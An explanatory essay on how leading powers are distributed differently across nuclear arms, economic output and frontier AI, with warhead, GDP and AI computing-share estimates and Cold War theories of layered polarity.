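# Mismatched polarity: when nuclear, economic and AI power are distributed differently

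## What polarity means and how it can differ by domain

In international relations, polarity means the number of leading powers, or poles, in the international system. A system with one pole is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with more than two is multipolar, although usage varies for systems with three. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, applies the word to any system of three or more great powers, while the Munich Security Conference, a yearly forum on defence and foreign policy, noted in its 2025 report that the word usually implies at least four or five. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two poles of the Cold War, and scholars largely agree that only the American pole was left by the 1990s. They disagree about the present, partly because the number of leading powers depends on what one counts. The United States and China lead in the most capable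 artificial intelligence (AI). Russia must be included when the measure is nuclear arms, and there may be several leaders when it is economic weight.

In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) give the standard definition of a pole. A pole has an especially large share of the resources that states can use to get what they want, and it must also excel in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, the economy, military might and competent institutions. A state is a pole only by comparison with other states. Because the definition concerns resources rather than influence, a pole can still fail to get its way. Real systems only approximate types such as bipolarity. Even during the Cold War, analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union had the full set of capabilities.

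Other definitions of a pole are less demanding. A Cato Institute essay calls it strange to require rough parity with the leading state. It counts as a pole any state that can shape the calculations of other leading countries in peace and make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles by this standard. Lind (2024) supports the looser view on parity, finding that many great powers since 1820 had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output but still competed fiercely.

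Scholars care about the number of poles because it changes whom a government has to watch and how easily it can judge the balance of power. A single pole has no rival to restrain it, and potential challengers can plainly see they are outmatched. Two poles watch each other obsessively and treat each other's gains as losses. The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Lind quotes, called bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". With three or more poles, a government must estimate a rival's strength and also guess which other powers would side with that rival in a war. Much of this reasoning depends on leaders' estimates of strength, so an ambiguous count could matter. Ikenberry and colleagues caution that the distribution of power is a starting point for explaining what states do and is rarely a sufficient explanation.

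### From one ranking to several

Most attempts to identify the poles combine all of a state's capabilities into a single ranking. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the best-known index, the Composite Index of National Capability, in the early 1970s. As *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024) describes, a state's score is the simple average of its shares of the world total on six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, fuel consumption (measured in coal equivalent), military personnel and military spending.

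An average of this kind hides how a state's power is spread across the indicators. Suppose one state has 10 per cent of the world total on all six indicators, and another has 30 per cent on two of them and nothing on the rest. Both score 10 per cent, but a rival would have reason to treat them very differently. None of the six indicators counts nuclear warheads or computing power.

Lind uses thresholds rather than averages. Lind starts from a list of past great powers on which historians and political scientists broadly agree, checks which statistics would have reproduced that list, and then identifies the states that reach the levels typical of those powers today. A state must meet both the economic and military thresholds, and only the United States and China do. Japan and Germany meet the economic threshold but not the military one, while India and Russia come close to the economic threshold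 but fall far short on military spending. Lind therefore calls the world bipolar.

This procedure seems sound for judging who can sustain a worldwide rivalry, but it is less good at showing who can destroy whom. It measures military power by spending, so Russia's nuclear arsenal, which is about as large as America's, barely registers. Lind also argues that a great power would have defeated Ukraine by now, but that is evidence about Russia's conventional army and influence, and it has little bearing on what Russian missiles could do.

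A single ranking of states loses little information when one state leads in every field, but it loses more when the leaders in one field trail in another. In 2006, according to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States had over a quarter of world output at current prices and 46 per cent of world military spending. Any plausible index would have ranked it first by a wide margin. The Munich Security Conference reports that some scholars now doubt that a pole has to be a great power in every dimension. In its own review of the evidence, it finds one leader in currencies, two in some comparisons of overall strength, and more in the economy.

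Poles can be counted separately in each domain, meaning each field in which power is measured on its own. Specialists on nuclear weapons already do this. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) use "nuclear tripolarity" to describe a world in which China joins the United States and Russia as a leading nuclear power, regardless of the three countries' economies. Mismatched polarity is a distribution of power in which the number or identity of the poles differs by domain.

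Domains can differ in their number of poles, as when three states lead in nuclear arms and two in AI. They can also have the same number of poles but different states in those positions. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). On that basis, one could say that nuclear arms and AI each have two poles, but the second pole is Russia in nuclear arms and China in AI. Which description fits today depends on whether China's growing arsenal already makes it a nuclear pole. On either count, Russia leads in nuclear arms but not in AI.

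### What power consists of in each domain

Nine states have nuclear warheads, but counting warheads is only the first step in measuring nuclear power, because nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. As Lieber and Press (2017) explain in *The New Era of Counterforce*, an arsenal has to survive an enemy's first strike and still inflict damage that the attacker would find unacceptable. This is called a second-strike capability, and a state can have nuclear weapons without it. The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons in 1949 but, by Lieber and Press's account, took until the early 1960s to deploy forces that could reliably survive an American attack and hit back.

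States protect their nuclear forces by putting missiles on submarines, building more silos than an attacker can be sure of destroying, and dispersing bombers in a crisis. How many warheads they need depends on what they plan to hit. Lieber and Press roughly estimate that a government that wanted to be certain of landing one hundred high-yield warheads on enemy cities might need a thousand in peacetime, assuming a first strike could destroy most of them. A government that plans to retaliate against hundreds of hardened military sites needs a far larger force. Two states with equal security against attack could therefore have very unequal stockpiles.

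The threat to a second-strike capability is counterforce, meaning attacks intended to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) uses the term in this sense. Military planners also use it more loosely for any strike on military targets rather than cities, whether or not the aim is to disarm. An arsenal can lose value without losing any warheads if a rival gets better at finding and hitting it. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing have already had some of this effect.

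Economic weight is harder to define. Its core is output, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The United States has the largest GDP at market exchange rates, but China has the largest at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. Market exchange rates are the better guide to what a state can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity to how many soldiers or engineers it can pay at home. Income per person is a poor guide to power by itself, because many small countries are rich. Lind found that total GDP, or GDP multiplied by GDP per person, identified the historical great powers much better.

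Trade and finance give a state other kinds of leverage. A government can close a large market to foreign firms or withhold a material that other countries' factories need. Even a fairly small economy can withhold a material if it controls the right resource. The dollar still dominates finance. Central banks hold it as their main reserve and traders settle most business in it, so economists speak of a "unipolar currency world", a phrase the Munich Security Conference repeats. The economic domain therefore has its own mismatch, with one leader in currency and at least two in output.

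Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the capacity to build them. A model is a program that developers train on huge quantities of text, images and other data until it can do many kinds of work, such as writing software or analysing intelligence reports. Training one takes computing power, which means data centres full of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. It also takes researchers and engineers who know how to train models at this scale, and there are fairly few of them. Few companies can design the chips, and fewer can manufacture them. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, so a state can lead in models and still depend on another territory for hardware.

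The capacity to build AI models matters because access to them is much easier to get. A government without a frontier laboratory can rent a foreign model or download an older one, but it cannot build the next one, and a foreign supplier can end the rental. A state also has to keep building to maintain its position, because a leading model may be ordinary within a year, whereas a nuclear warhead can stay in service for decades.

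AI also differs from nuclear arms in a more basic way, because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the whole economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing the two fields, gives this as the main reason scholars tend to resist calling the whole AI competition an arms race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI may transform the foundations of both economic and military power, by automating labour and by giving one side the means to dominate its rivals. If so, one could object to treating AI as a separate domain, since a lead in AI that quickly produced wealth and military advantage would soon give the other domains the same distribution of power. If that conversion were slow or partial, states would have very uneven power across the domains for years.

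### Where the main powers stand

The table gives rough positions only.

| | Nuclear arms | Economic weight | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading, level with Russia | Leading, with the dominant currency | Leading |
| China | Third, and growing fastest | Leading | Leading |
| Russia | Leading, level with the United States | Well below the leaders | Well below the leaders |
| European Union | No arsenal of its own; France has one | Leading if its members act together | Below the leaders |
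| India | Small arsenal | Large and rising, well below the top two | Below the leaders |
| Japan | None; relies on American protection | Large and wealthy, below the top two | Below the leaders |

The last column reflects fairly wide agreement. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls the United States and China the two AI superpowers, though it argues that they are on different paths, and Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) describes a race between two countries that might yet become multipolar. France, India and the United Kingdom are strong in science, but UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary from a Mexican university, places them among the countries at risk of marginalisation. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that international AI research is dividing into two spheres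 of influence. This is weaker evidence for two poles than it may appear, because polarisation (how far countries cluster into camps) is different from polarity, and scientists can work together across borders even if none of their governments can train a frontier model.

The European Union is the hardest to place because it is not a state. Its common trade policy, and the currency most of its members share, make it a single actor in parts of the economic domain. On security, Beijing, Moscow and Washington talk to Paris and Berlin and rarely seek out Brussels, according to Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* (2023). Russia has the most lopsided profile of the six. Japan's is lopsided in the other direction, with a large economy and no nuclear weapons.

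People disagree about how countries with these uneven profiles rank. The survey behind the Munich Security Conference's report covered the G7 group of rich democracies along with Brazil, India, China and South Africa. On average, more than 80 per cent of respondents called the United States, China and Russia great powers, although Lind does not count Russia as one. In India, 78 per cent of respondents considered their own country a great power, but China and Japan were the only other countries surveyed where a majority agreed. The conference had no comparable data on political leaders, but if they disagree about rank in a similar way to citizens, the disagreement could be dangerous.

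Mismatched polarity is a danger in its own right only if it leads at least one government to wrongly expect another to yield. In a crisis, for example, the Russian government might look at its warheads and expect Washington to treat it as an equal, while the American government might look at its lead in AI and its much larger economy and expect Moscow to give way. Each would be right about the domain it was considering but could be badly wrong about what the other would do. They may not make this mistake, since both know that Russia has a vast arsenal and no frontier AI. Even if they read the balance correctly, they could still fight because they want incompatible things.

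## Counting the leading powers in each domain

There are two main ways to turn shares of power into a number of poles. One is a threshold, which counts every state that has at least some fraction of the leader's share, such as half. The other is the effective number of poles, N, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of all states in a domain:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Squaring makes large shares count much more than small ones. If three states each have a third of the total, N is 3, and adding a fourth state with a tiny share barely changes it.

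Suppose three states have 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the total. If a pole needs at least half the leader's share, which is 25 per cent here, there are two poles. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42) gives about 2.4 instead. The extra 0.4 reflects the third state, which falls below the threshold but still counts in the second measure.

Both methods have weaknesses. A threshold can separate states that are nearly equal, since a state with 51 per cent of the leader's share counts as a pole and one with 49 per cent does not. N avoids this problem, but very different domains can have the same N. It is 2.8 when one state holds 60 per cent of the total and many tiny rivals share the rest, and it is also 2.8 for the world's nuclear warheads, where the two leading states are almost level. N is a good summary of how concentrated a domain is, but identifying the leaders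 requires a threshold.

### The newest figures

Governments keep the size of their arsenals secret, so the nuclear figures are estimates. The standard source is *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists has updated to the start of 2026. It estimates that military stockpiles hold 9,745 warheads: 4,400 in Russia, 3,700 in the United States, 620 in China, 290 in France, 225 in the United Kingdom, 190 in India, 170 in Pakistan, 90 in Israel and 60 in North Korea. Russia's share is 45.2 per cent and America's is 38.0 per cent. Squared, these shares are 0.204 and 0.144, and the squared shares of the other seven states total 0.006. The sum is 0.354, so N, the reciprocal, is 2.8.

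Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecasts of economic output at market exchange rates. The forecasts for this year are $32.6 trillion for the United States and $21.6 trillion for China, out of a world total of just over $128 trillion. Calculating N requires a longer list of countries, such as World Report Now's *GDP by country*, which uses World Bank data for 2025. In that list, the squared shares of the ten largest economies add up to 0.103. About 200 smaller economies make up the remaining third of world output. None is larger than Canada, the tenth, so together they can add at most 0.007, which puts N between 9.1 and 9.7. The US and Chinese shares in the IMF's 2026 forecasts are nearly the same as in the 2025 data, so N should be similar this year.

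Up-to-date figures at purchasing power parity are harder to find. *專家：俄經濟按PPP全球第四印證制裁未能撼動其體量* (2026), by the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, lists 2026 forecasts that it attributes to the IMF: $43.5 trillion for China, $31.8 trillion for the United States, $19.1 trillion for India and $7.3 trillion for Russia. A state outlet has reason to flatter Russia, but China's lead of $11.7 trillion over the United States matches the one in StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses the IMF's forecasts of October 2025. These figures are therefore about a year older than the ones at market rates. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the world total at $222.8 trillion, which gives an N between 12 and 15.

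There is no agreed unit for measuring AI power. The best data on computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips used to train and run AI models. It uses each chip's rated top speed to convert it into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The squares of these shares are 0.518 and 0.010. The other 18 per cent adds between nothing and 0.032 to their sum, depending on how many countries share it, so N is 1.8 or 1.9.

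Ownership gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about 25 per cent. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The nationality of the remaining owners is partly unknown. If they were all American, N would be 1.1, and if they were scattered across many countries, it would be close to 2.

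MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank research note that draws on Epoch's data, is more favourable to China. It gives the United States about 75 per cent of frontier AI computing power and China 15 per cent, which is still only a fifth of the American share. The squares of these shares are 0.563 and 0.023, the rest of the world adds very little, and N is 1.7.

| Measure | Largest shares of the world total | States with at least half the leader's share | N | Source |
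|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled warheads, 2026 | Russia 45%, US 38%, China 6%, France 3% | Russia, US | 2.8 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Deployed warheads, 2026 | Russia 45%, US 44%, France 7%, UK 3% | Russia, US | 2.5 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| GDP at market rates, 2026 (N from 2025) | US 25%, China 17% | US, China | 9.1–9.7 | Voronoi; World Report Now |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2026 | China 20%, US 14%, India 9%, Russia 3% | China, US | 12–15 | 俄羅斯衛星通訊社; IMF |
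| AI computing power by location, since 2022 | US 72%, China 10% | US | 1.8–1.9 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | US over 70%, China 5% | US | 1.1–2.0 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier AI computing power, 2025–26 | US 75%, China 15% | US | 1.7 | MUFG |

The threshold of half the leader's share is arbitrary, but moving it often makes no difference. For stockpiled warheads, any threshold between 15 and 84 per cent gives the same two poles. For GDP at market rates, any threshold between about 17 and 63 per cent does so. The choice matters more for GDP at purchasing power parity, where India has 44 per cent of China's output. Lind found that past great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leader's output, which would justify a lower threshold and make India a third economic pole on that measure.

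The half-share threshold gives two nuclear poles, two economic poles and one AI pole. None of the rows gives the familiar pattern of two AI poles, three nuclear poles and several economic poles. Getting that pattern requires other ways of counting, some of which are easier to defend than others.

### Two, three or more nuclear poles

Counting deployed rather than stockpiled warheads makes little difference for the two leading powers but more for the others. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use at fairly short notice. Russia has 1,796 and the United States 1,770, including about 100 bombs in Europe. France is third with 280, followed by the United Kingdom with 120. China has perhaps 34, less than 1 per cent of the total, because it keeps most of its warheads in storage. India has about 12, according to The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted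 on missiles during peacetime*, and may deploy them only occasionally.

Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the number of poles. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than the figure above, but using the higher number leaves N at 2.8. The estimates have had less independent checking than the number of publications suggests, because Kristensen and Korda also produce the figures for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *World nuclear forces* (2026). They also lost a source of official data in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired without a replacement.

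The case for three nuclear poles cannot rest on China's share of warheads. China has 14 per cent as many as Russia, and it would need 2,200 to reach half of Russia's present stockpile. The US Department of Defense has predicted about 1,000 by 2030. According to SIPRI, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, even a stockpile above that level would be only about a quarter as large as America's or Russia's. With 1,000 Chinese warheads and no change elsewhere, N would rise to 3.0. This would not by itself show tripolarity, because much of the excess over 2 comes from the six smallest arsenals. Without those six, today's N would be 2.3.

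A better case for a third pole rests on second-strike capability. The number of poles then depends heavily on how secure a state's capability must be to count.

One demanding test is Lieber and Press's rough estimate of a thousand warheads in peacetime. Only Russia and the United States have that many now, and China could join them around 2030. A lenient test is whether some weapons would probably survive an attack. A British submarine carries around 40 warheads, so even one that escaped could do appalling damage. Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and probably China pass this test, which makes five. India might be a sixth, since one of its submarines may sometimes carry warheads on patrol. Too little is known about the forces of Israel, Pakistan and North Korea to place them with any confidence.

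Three is therefore an intermediate answer, and it depends on China's expected growth as well as its current forces. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, may have nuclear warheads aboard a submarine on near-continuous patrol, and is developing an early-warning system. They conclude that China appears to be deploying some warheads to strengthen its second-strike capability. Neither France nor the United Kingdom is building on anything like this scale. It is therefore reasonable to call China a third nuclear pole, as long as one accepts that most of the warheads to match its launchers are not yet in place.

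### Why the economy seems to have many poles

The world economy looks very multipolar, with an N of more than 9, partly because the calculation includes every country. The hundreds of small shares raise N even though none of those countries could challenge the United States or China. Only nine states have nuclear warheads, and if one includes only the nine largest economies to match, N falls to 4.1. Comparing the two domains without this adjustment exaggerates the difference between them.

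By the adjusted figure, economic output is still more widely distributed than warheads. The seven economies after the top two produced about $26 trillion in 2025, more than China did, while the seven nuclear states after Russia and the United States have 17 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. Whether this makes the economic domain multipolar depends on the middle-sized economies' ability to act together. None of them comes close to the United States on its own. Germany, which has the third-largest GDP at market rates, produces about a sixth as much.

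The European Union is the main case in which countries do combine. The threshold for an economic pole, half of American output, was $15.4 trillion in 2025. Germany, France and Italy together produced $11.1 trillion, and the other 24 members bring the EU's total to roughly $20 trillion, slightly more than China's. Treating the EU as one unit therefore raises the threshold count from two economic poles to three, but it lowers N from above 9 to about 7.6, because merging states always makes a domain more concentrated.

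Whether to count the EU as a single economic power depends on the dispute. Three is the better count of economic powers in a trade war, but not in a contest over military spending. Treating the EU as one power would not change the number of nuclear or AI poles, because it would have only France's warheads and, by MUFG's estimate, less than 5 per cent of AI computing power.

Russia's economy ranks fourth at purchasing power parity and eighth at market rates. MercoPress' *IMF expects Brazil to become the 8th largest economy* (2026) reports that Brazil should overtake it at market rates in 2027. Russia is not near the threshold on either measure, since its output is 17 per cent of the leader's at purchasing power parity and 8 per cent at market rates.

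The economic domain has two poles if only states count. It has three if the EU counts as a single power, or if the threshold is low enough to include India. It has "many" only in the sense that a lot of output comes from outside the leading economies.

### Whether AI has one pole or two

By share of computing power alone, AI is unipolar, since China has about a seventh as much AI computing power on its territory as the United States. Commentators usually count two poles. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as largely under the control of the United States and China, which is true of the two combined but leaves out the gap between them.

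N is nearly 2 because a single state has 72 per cent of the total and nobody else has much, so it does not support the two-pole view. If the AI computers now in China were scattered across dozens of other countries, N would rise slightly, from 1.89 to 1.93, which shows that China's presence as a distinct second power does not bring N close to 2.

Other evidence on capacity points the same way:

- Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that Epoch tracks are in China. The list covers about a quarter of world capacity, so it could miss Chinese sites.
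- Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch's estimate. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.
- China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

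The gap also seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, puts the American share of new computing power at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. According to the report, China lags partly because it relies more on slower chips, so it has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their combined performance.

These figures probably understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total was around 20 million, so adding the median would raise China's share from just over 5 per cent to about 8, and adding the highest estimate would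 raise it to about 12. Rented capacity could add more. China's share would still be well below half of the American share with these additions, but the ownership figure is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can train.

The computing power a country's companies own can also differ from the computing power located there for reasons unrelated to China. American companies build data centres in other countries, and most laboratories use chips that belong to someone else. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from cloud providers. A government may be able to regulate a data centre on its soil, restrict a company with headquarters there, or do neither very effectively. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) argues that, across the whole supply chain, a company's home country and the place where it operates give governments different options, and neither connection by itself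 establishes control. So "72 per cent of computing power is in the United States" does not mean that the American government has that share to use, whereas warheads are in government hands everywhere.

The argument for two poles is much stronger when based on models. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The United States had this small lead despite 23 times as much private investment in AI in 2025 ($285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China). A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, attributes nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models to these two countries.

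China can stay this close with so little computing power because training the best model takes only a fraction of what a country has. Frontier laboratories did not use most of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of it does other work, such as answering users' questions and choosing advertisements. A country with a tenth of the total can come near the frontier by concentrating its chips on a few models, but it cannot run those models on the same scale. If two countries have equally good AI agents but one can run seven times as many, that country has a large advantage in a war or a research programme.

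Leaderboard scores are not shares, so they cannot be used to calculate N. A threshold of half the top score would be useless because mediocre models also exceed it. The 2.7-point gap is nine months old, a long time in AI, and public rankings leave out any stronger models that laboratories have not released.

It seems fairest to say that the United States and China can both build models near the frontier, but the United States leads in the capacity to use them. Describing AI as having two poles is safe if it means that both could build the next generation of models without relying on a foreign laboratory, but misleading if it suggests that they are equal. The description may also stop being accurate. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. If training the best models comes to need a much larger share of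 each country's computing power, the American lead in capacity would become a lead in models too.

### Poles in every domain and in only one

China's position shows why the same rule should apply in each domain. China has 14 per cent as many stockpiled warheads as Russia, the leader, and 14 per cent as much located AI computing power as America, so its share alone can't justify calling it an AI pole but not a nuclear one. Counting by share gives two nuclear poles and one AI pole. Counting by whether a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack or build a model near the frontier gives at least three nuclear poles and two AI poles. The common description of three nuclear poles and two AI poles is therefore consistent, because it counts by capability in both domains, although a looser standard for retaliation would add France and the United Kingdom.

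The United States is the only state that passes the half-share threshold on every measure in the table. China passes on both measures of GDP, but not on warheads or computing power. If poles are counted by capability instead, China is a pole in all three domains. Much of the disagreement over whether the world is bipolar is about whether China is a partial pole or a full one.

India approaches the threshold only in GDP at purchasing power parity. The EU passes the threshold in economic weight if its members are counted as one. France and the United Kingdom are poles only in nuclear arms, and only if any ability to retaliate is enough to qualify. Japan, despite its wealth, is not a pole on any measure.

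Russia's position is the clearest after that of the United States. It is a nuclear pole whether one counts stockpiled warheads, deployed warheads or the ability to retaliate. It is not an economic pole at either set of prices, even if the threshold is only a quarter of the leader's output. In AI, Russia is one of the many countries outside the United States, China and the EU that together have only about 5 per cent of computing power, according to MUFG's figures.

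## Theories that treat power as having several levels

Counting nuclear, economic and AI poles separately is useful only if strength in one domain does not quickly become strength in the others. Scholars have argued about this since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union had far more military power than anyone else, yet much weaker states, including their own allies, often ignored what they wanted.

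### Layers in the Cold War

The early debate was about which number of poles was safest. Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist in international relations, favoured two, while Karl Deutsch and David Singer favoured many. Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, found drawbacks in both. Two superpowers treat every region as important, so a small war anywhere can draw them in. When there are many powers, conflicts are more frequent, though each power has less at stake in any one of them.

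Rosecrance therefore proposed a mixture, "bi-multipolarity", with two superpowers above several independent major powers. The superpowers would restrain wars among the major powers, which would mediate between the superpowers and act as a buffer. Rosecrance expected conflict to continue but to stay within limits.

South Asia in the 1960s fits this fairly well. Oran Young's *Political Discontinuities in the International System* (1968), which credits Rosecrance with the idea of a layered system, notes that the superpowers tacitly coordinated their policies over the 1962 war between China and India at about the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when they were close to war with each other. They also cooperated in the United Nations (UN) Security Council to stop the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1965, and the Soviet Union then mediated at Tashkent with American approval. Vietnam fits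 much less well, since the superpowers armed opposite sides there for years.

The levels in Rosecrance's system are ranks of states. Stanley Hoffmann and Henry Kissinger came closer to separating kinds of power in 1968. In *Gulliver's Troubles*, Hoffmann described three layers. The foundation was bipolar because only two states could destroy all the others. In the "polycentric" layer above it, smaller states could defy the superpowers because fear of nuclear war kept the superpowers from using much of their strength. A third, multipolar layer was beginning to form as more states acquired nuclear weapons. Brown (1968), in *Book Review of Stanley Hoffman's Gulliver's Troubles*, summarises this as a "multi-hierarchical" system in which Washington and Moscow would have to learn moderation and work more through international organisations. That conclusion is more a recommendation than a prediction,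 and it is hard to test.

In *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy*, Kissinger argued that military bipolarity was helping to make the world politically multipolar. He expected no country or group of countries to challenge the superpowers' military lead for at least ten years. But an ally that knew the United States had to defend it for America's own sake had no reason to obey in return for protection. Newly independent states could also count on each superpower to stop the other from dominating them.

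Nuclear weapons added to the problem because few threats to use them were believable, even against countries that could not retaliate. Kissinger thought a radio transmitter could put more pressure on a government that was weak at home than a squadron of B-52 bombers could. But nuclear weapons still affected the balance between the strongest states. Kissinger judged that China had gained more military power by building them than it would have by conquering all of Southeast Asia.

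If Kissinger was right, increasing one kind of power can reduce another. A firmer American guarantee makes a European ally safer and therefore freer to disagree with Washington. An index that averages a state's military and political strength would not show this tradeoff.

Kissinger predicted a less rigid world that would be harder to manage. His forecast about military power was correct for the following decade. His claim that the age of the superpowers was ending was at best premature, since the Soviet Union lasted until 1991 and the United States remained a superpower for much longer.

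### Keohane and Nye's test

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye tried to find out when separate counts explain more than a single one. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), they asked who sets the international rules in a particular field and why those rules change. They compared four models:

- Economic process: trade and technology outgrow the old rules, and governments rewrite them to keep the economic benefits.
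- Overall structure: the states with the most power overall, especially military power, set the rules in every field.
- Issue structure: the states with the most power in a given field set its rules, because power does not carry over easily from other fields.
- International organisation: existing institutions, voting rules and contacts between officials shape the outcome, even after the distribution of power has changed.

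The issue structure model is closest to the idea of mismatched polarity. If it is correct, a state could lead in nuclear arms and still have little influence over the rules for AI.

Keohane and Nye applied the models to the history of two fields, the oceans and money, from about 1920 to the mid-1970s. The models are easy to tell apart only when different states lead in different fields. In 1944, when governments agreed on the Bretton Woods monetary system, the United States led in both finance and arms, so the overall structure and issue structure models both predict that it would write the rules.

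The oceans give a clearer comparison. Until the Second World War, most states could claim only a narrow strip of coastal water, and Britain, long the strongest naval power, upheld that rule, as the overall structure model would predict. The same model predicts that the rule should have survived after 1945, when the United States had by far the strongest navy, but it gradually broke down. The United States claimed the resources of its own continental shelf in 1945, several Latin American states went further and claimed 200 miles of sea, and Ecuador seized American tuna boats without a naval attack in response. From 1967 states argued over the issue in the UN, where each had one vote and poor coastal states were numerous. The international organisation model explains this last period best. The coastal states largely got their way, and the UN convention of 1982 gave every coastal state economic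 rights out to 200 nautical miles.

The most revealing monetary case is from 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. The United States looked weak under the existing rules because it owed far more than its gold reserves could cover. In *Power and Interdependence revisited*, Keohane and Nye (1987) stress that their analysis had instead emphasised America's underlying strength. Its creditors had influence only while Washington was willing to follow the rules, and when it stopped, other countries had to adjust. The issue structure model can explain this only if a state's power includes its ability to change the rules as well as its position under them.

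Which models worked depended on the conditions in each field. Keohane and Nye contrasted a realist world, where force is usable and security comes first, with "complex interdependence", where many channels connect societies, no issue always has priority, and governments do not use force against one another. According to *Ordem Internacional e Hierarquia*, a chapter of a Brazilian thesis on the book, only the overall structure and economic process models gave adequate explanations when conditions were close to the realist picture, and only the issue structure and international organisation models did so under complex interdependence.

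This evidence is useful, but it comes from a small number of rule changes in two fields, neither of them mainly about security. How close each period was to either set of conditions was also a matter of judgment. Keohane later wrote that neither set fully described world politics and that regions and issues varied in how close they came to each. If the result holds more widely, separate counts should explain bargaining over chip supplies or AI standards fairly well. They should explain less in a military crisis, when governments may use every kind of power they have.

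### One superpower, three boards and three orders

After the Soviet collapse, scholars had to describe a world with one superpower that could not dictate terms to other states. In *The Lonely Superpower* (1999), Huntington called this world "uni-multipolar". He placed the United States at the top because it led in every domain. He placed major regional powers such as Russia, China, India, Brazil and a French-German partnership on the second level, and secondary regional powers such as Britain, Ukraine, Japan and Pakistan on the third.

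In Huntington's system, settling an important international issue takes the superpower and some combination of major powers. The superpower can also block action by the others. Secondary powers often side with the superpower because they fear the larger state next door. The major powers resent the superpower and have reason to form a coalition against it, but Huntington gave several reasons why they had not. For example, they wanted access to the American market, and Russia was reluctant to become China's junior partner.

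Huntington expected this system to last one or two decades and then become truly multipolar. His prediction about secondary powers looks good, since Ukraine and Japan both rely on American help against a stronger neighbour. His prediction about multipolarity looks weaker, because he listed China as one of several regional powers, and its economic output has since grown far larger than that of the others.

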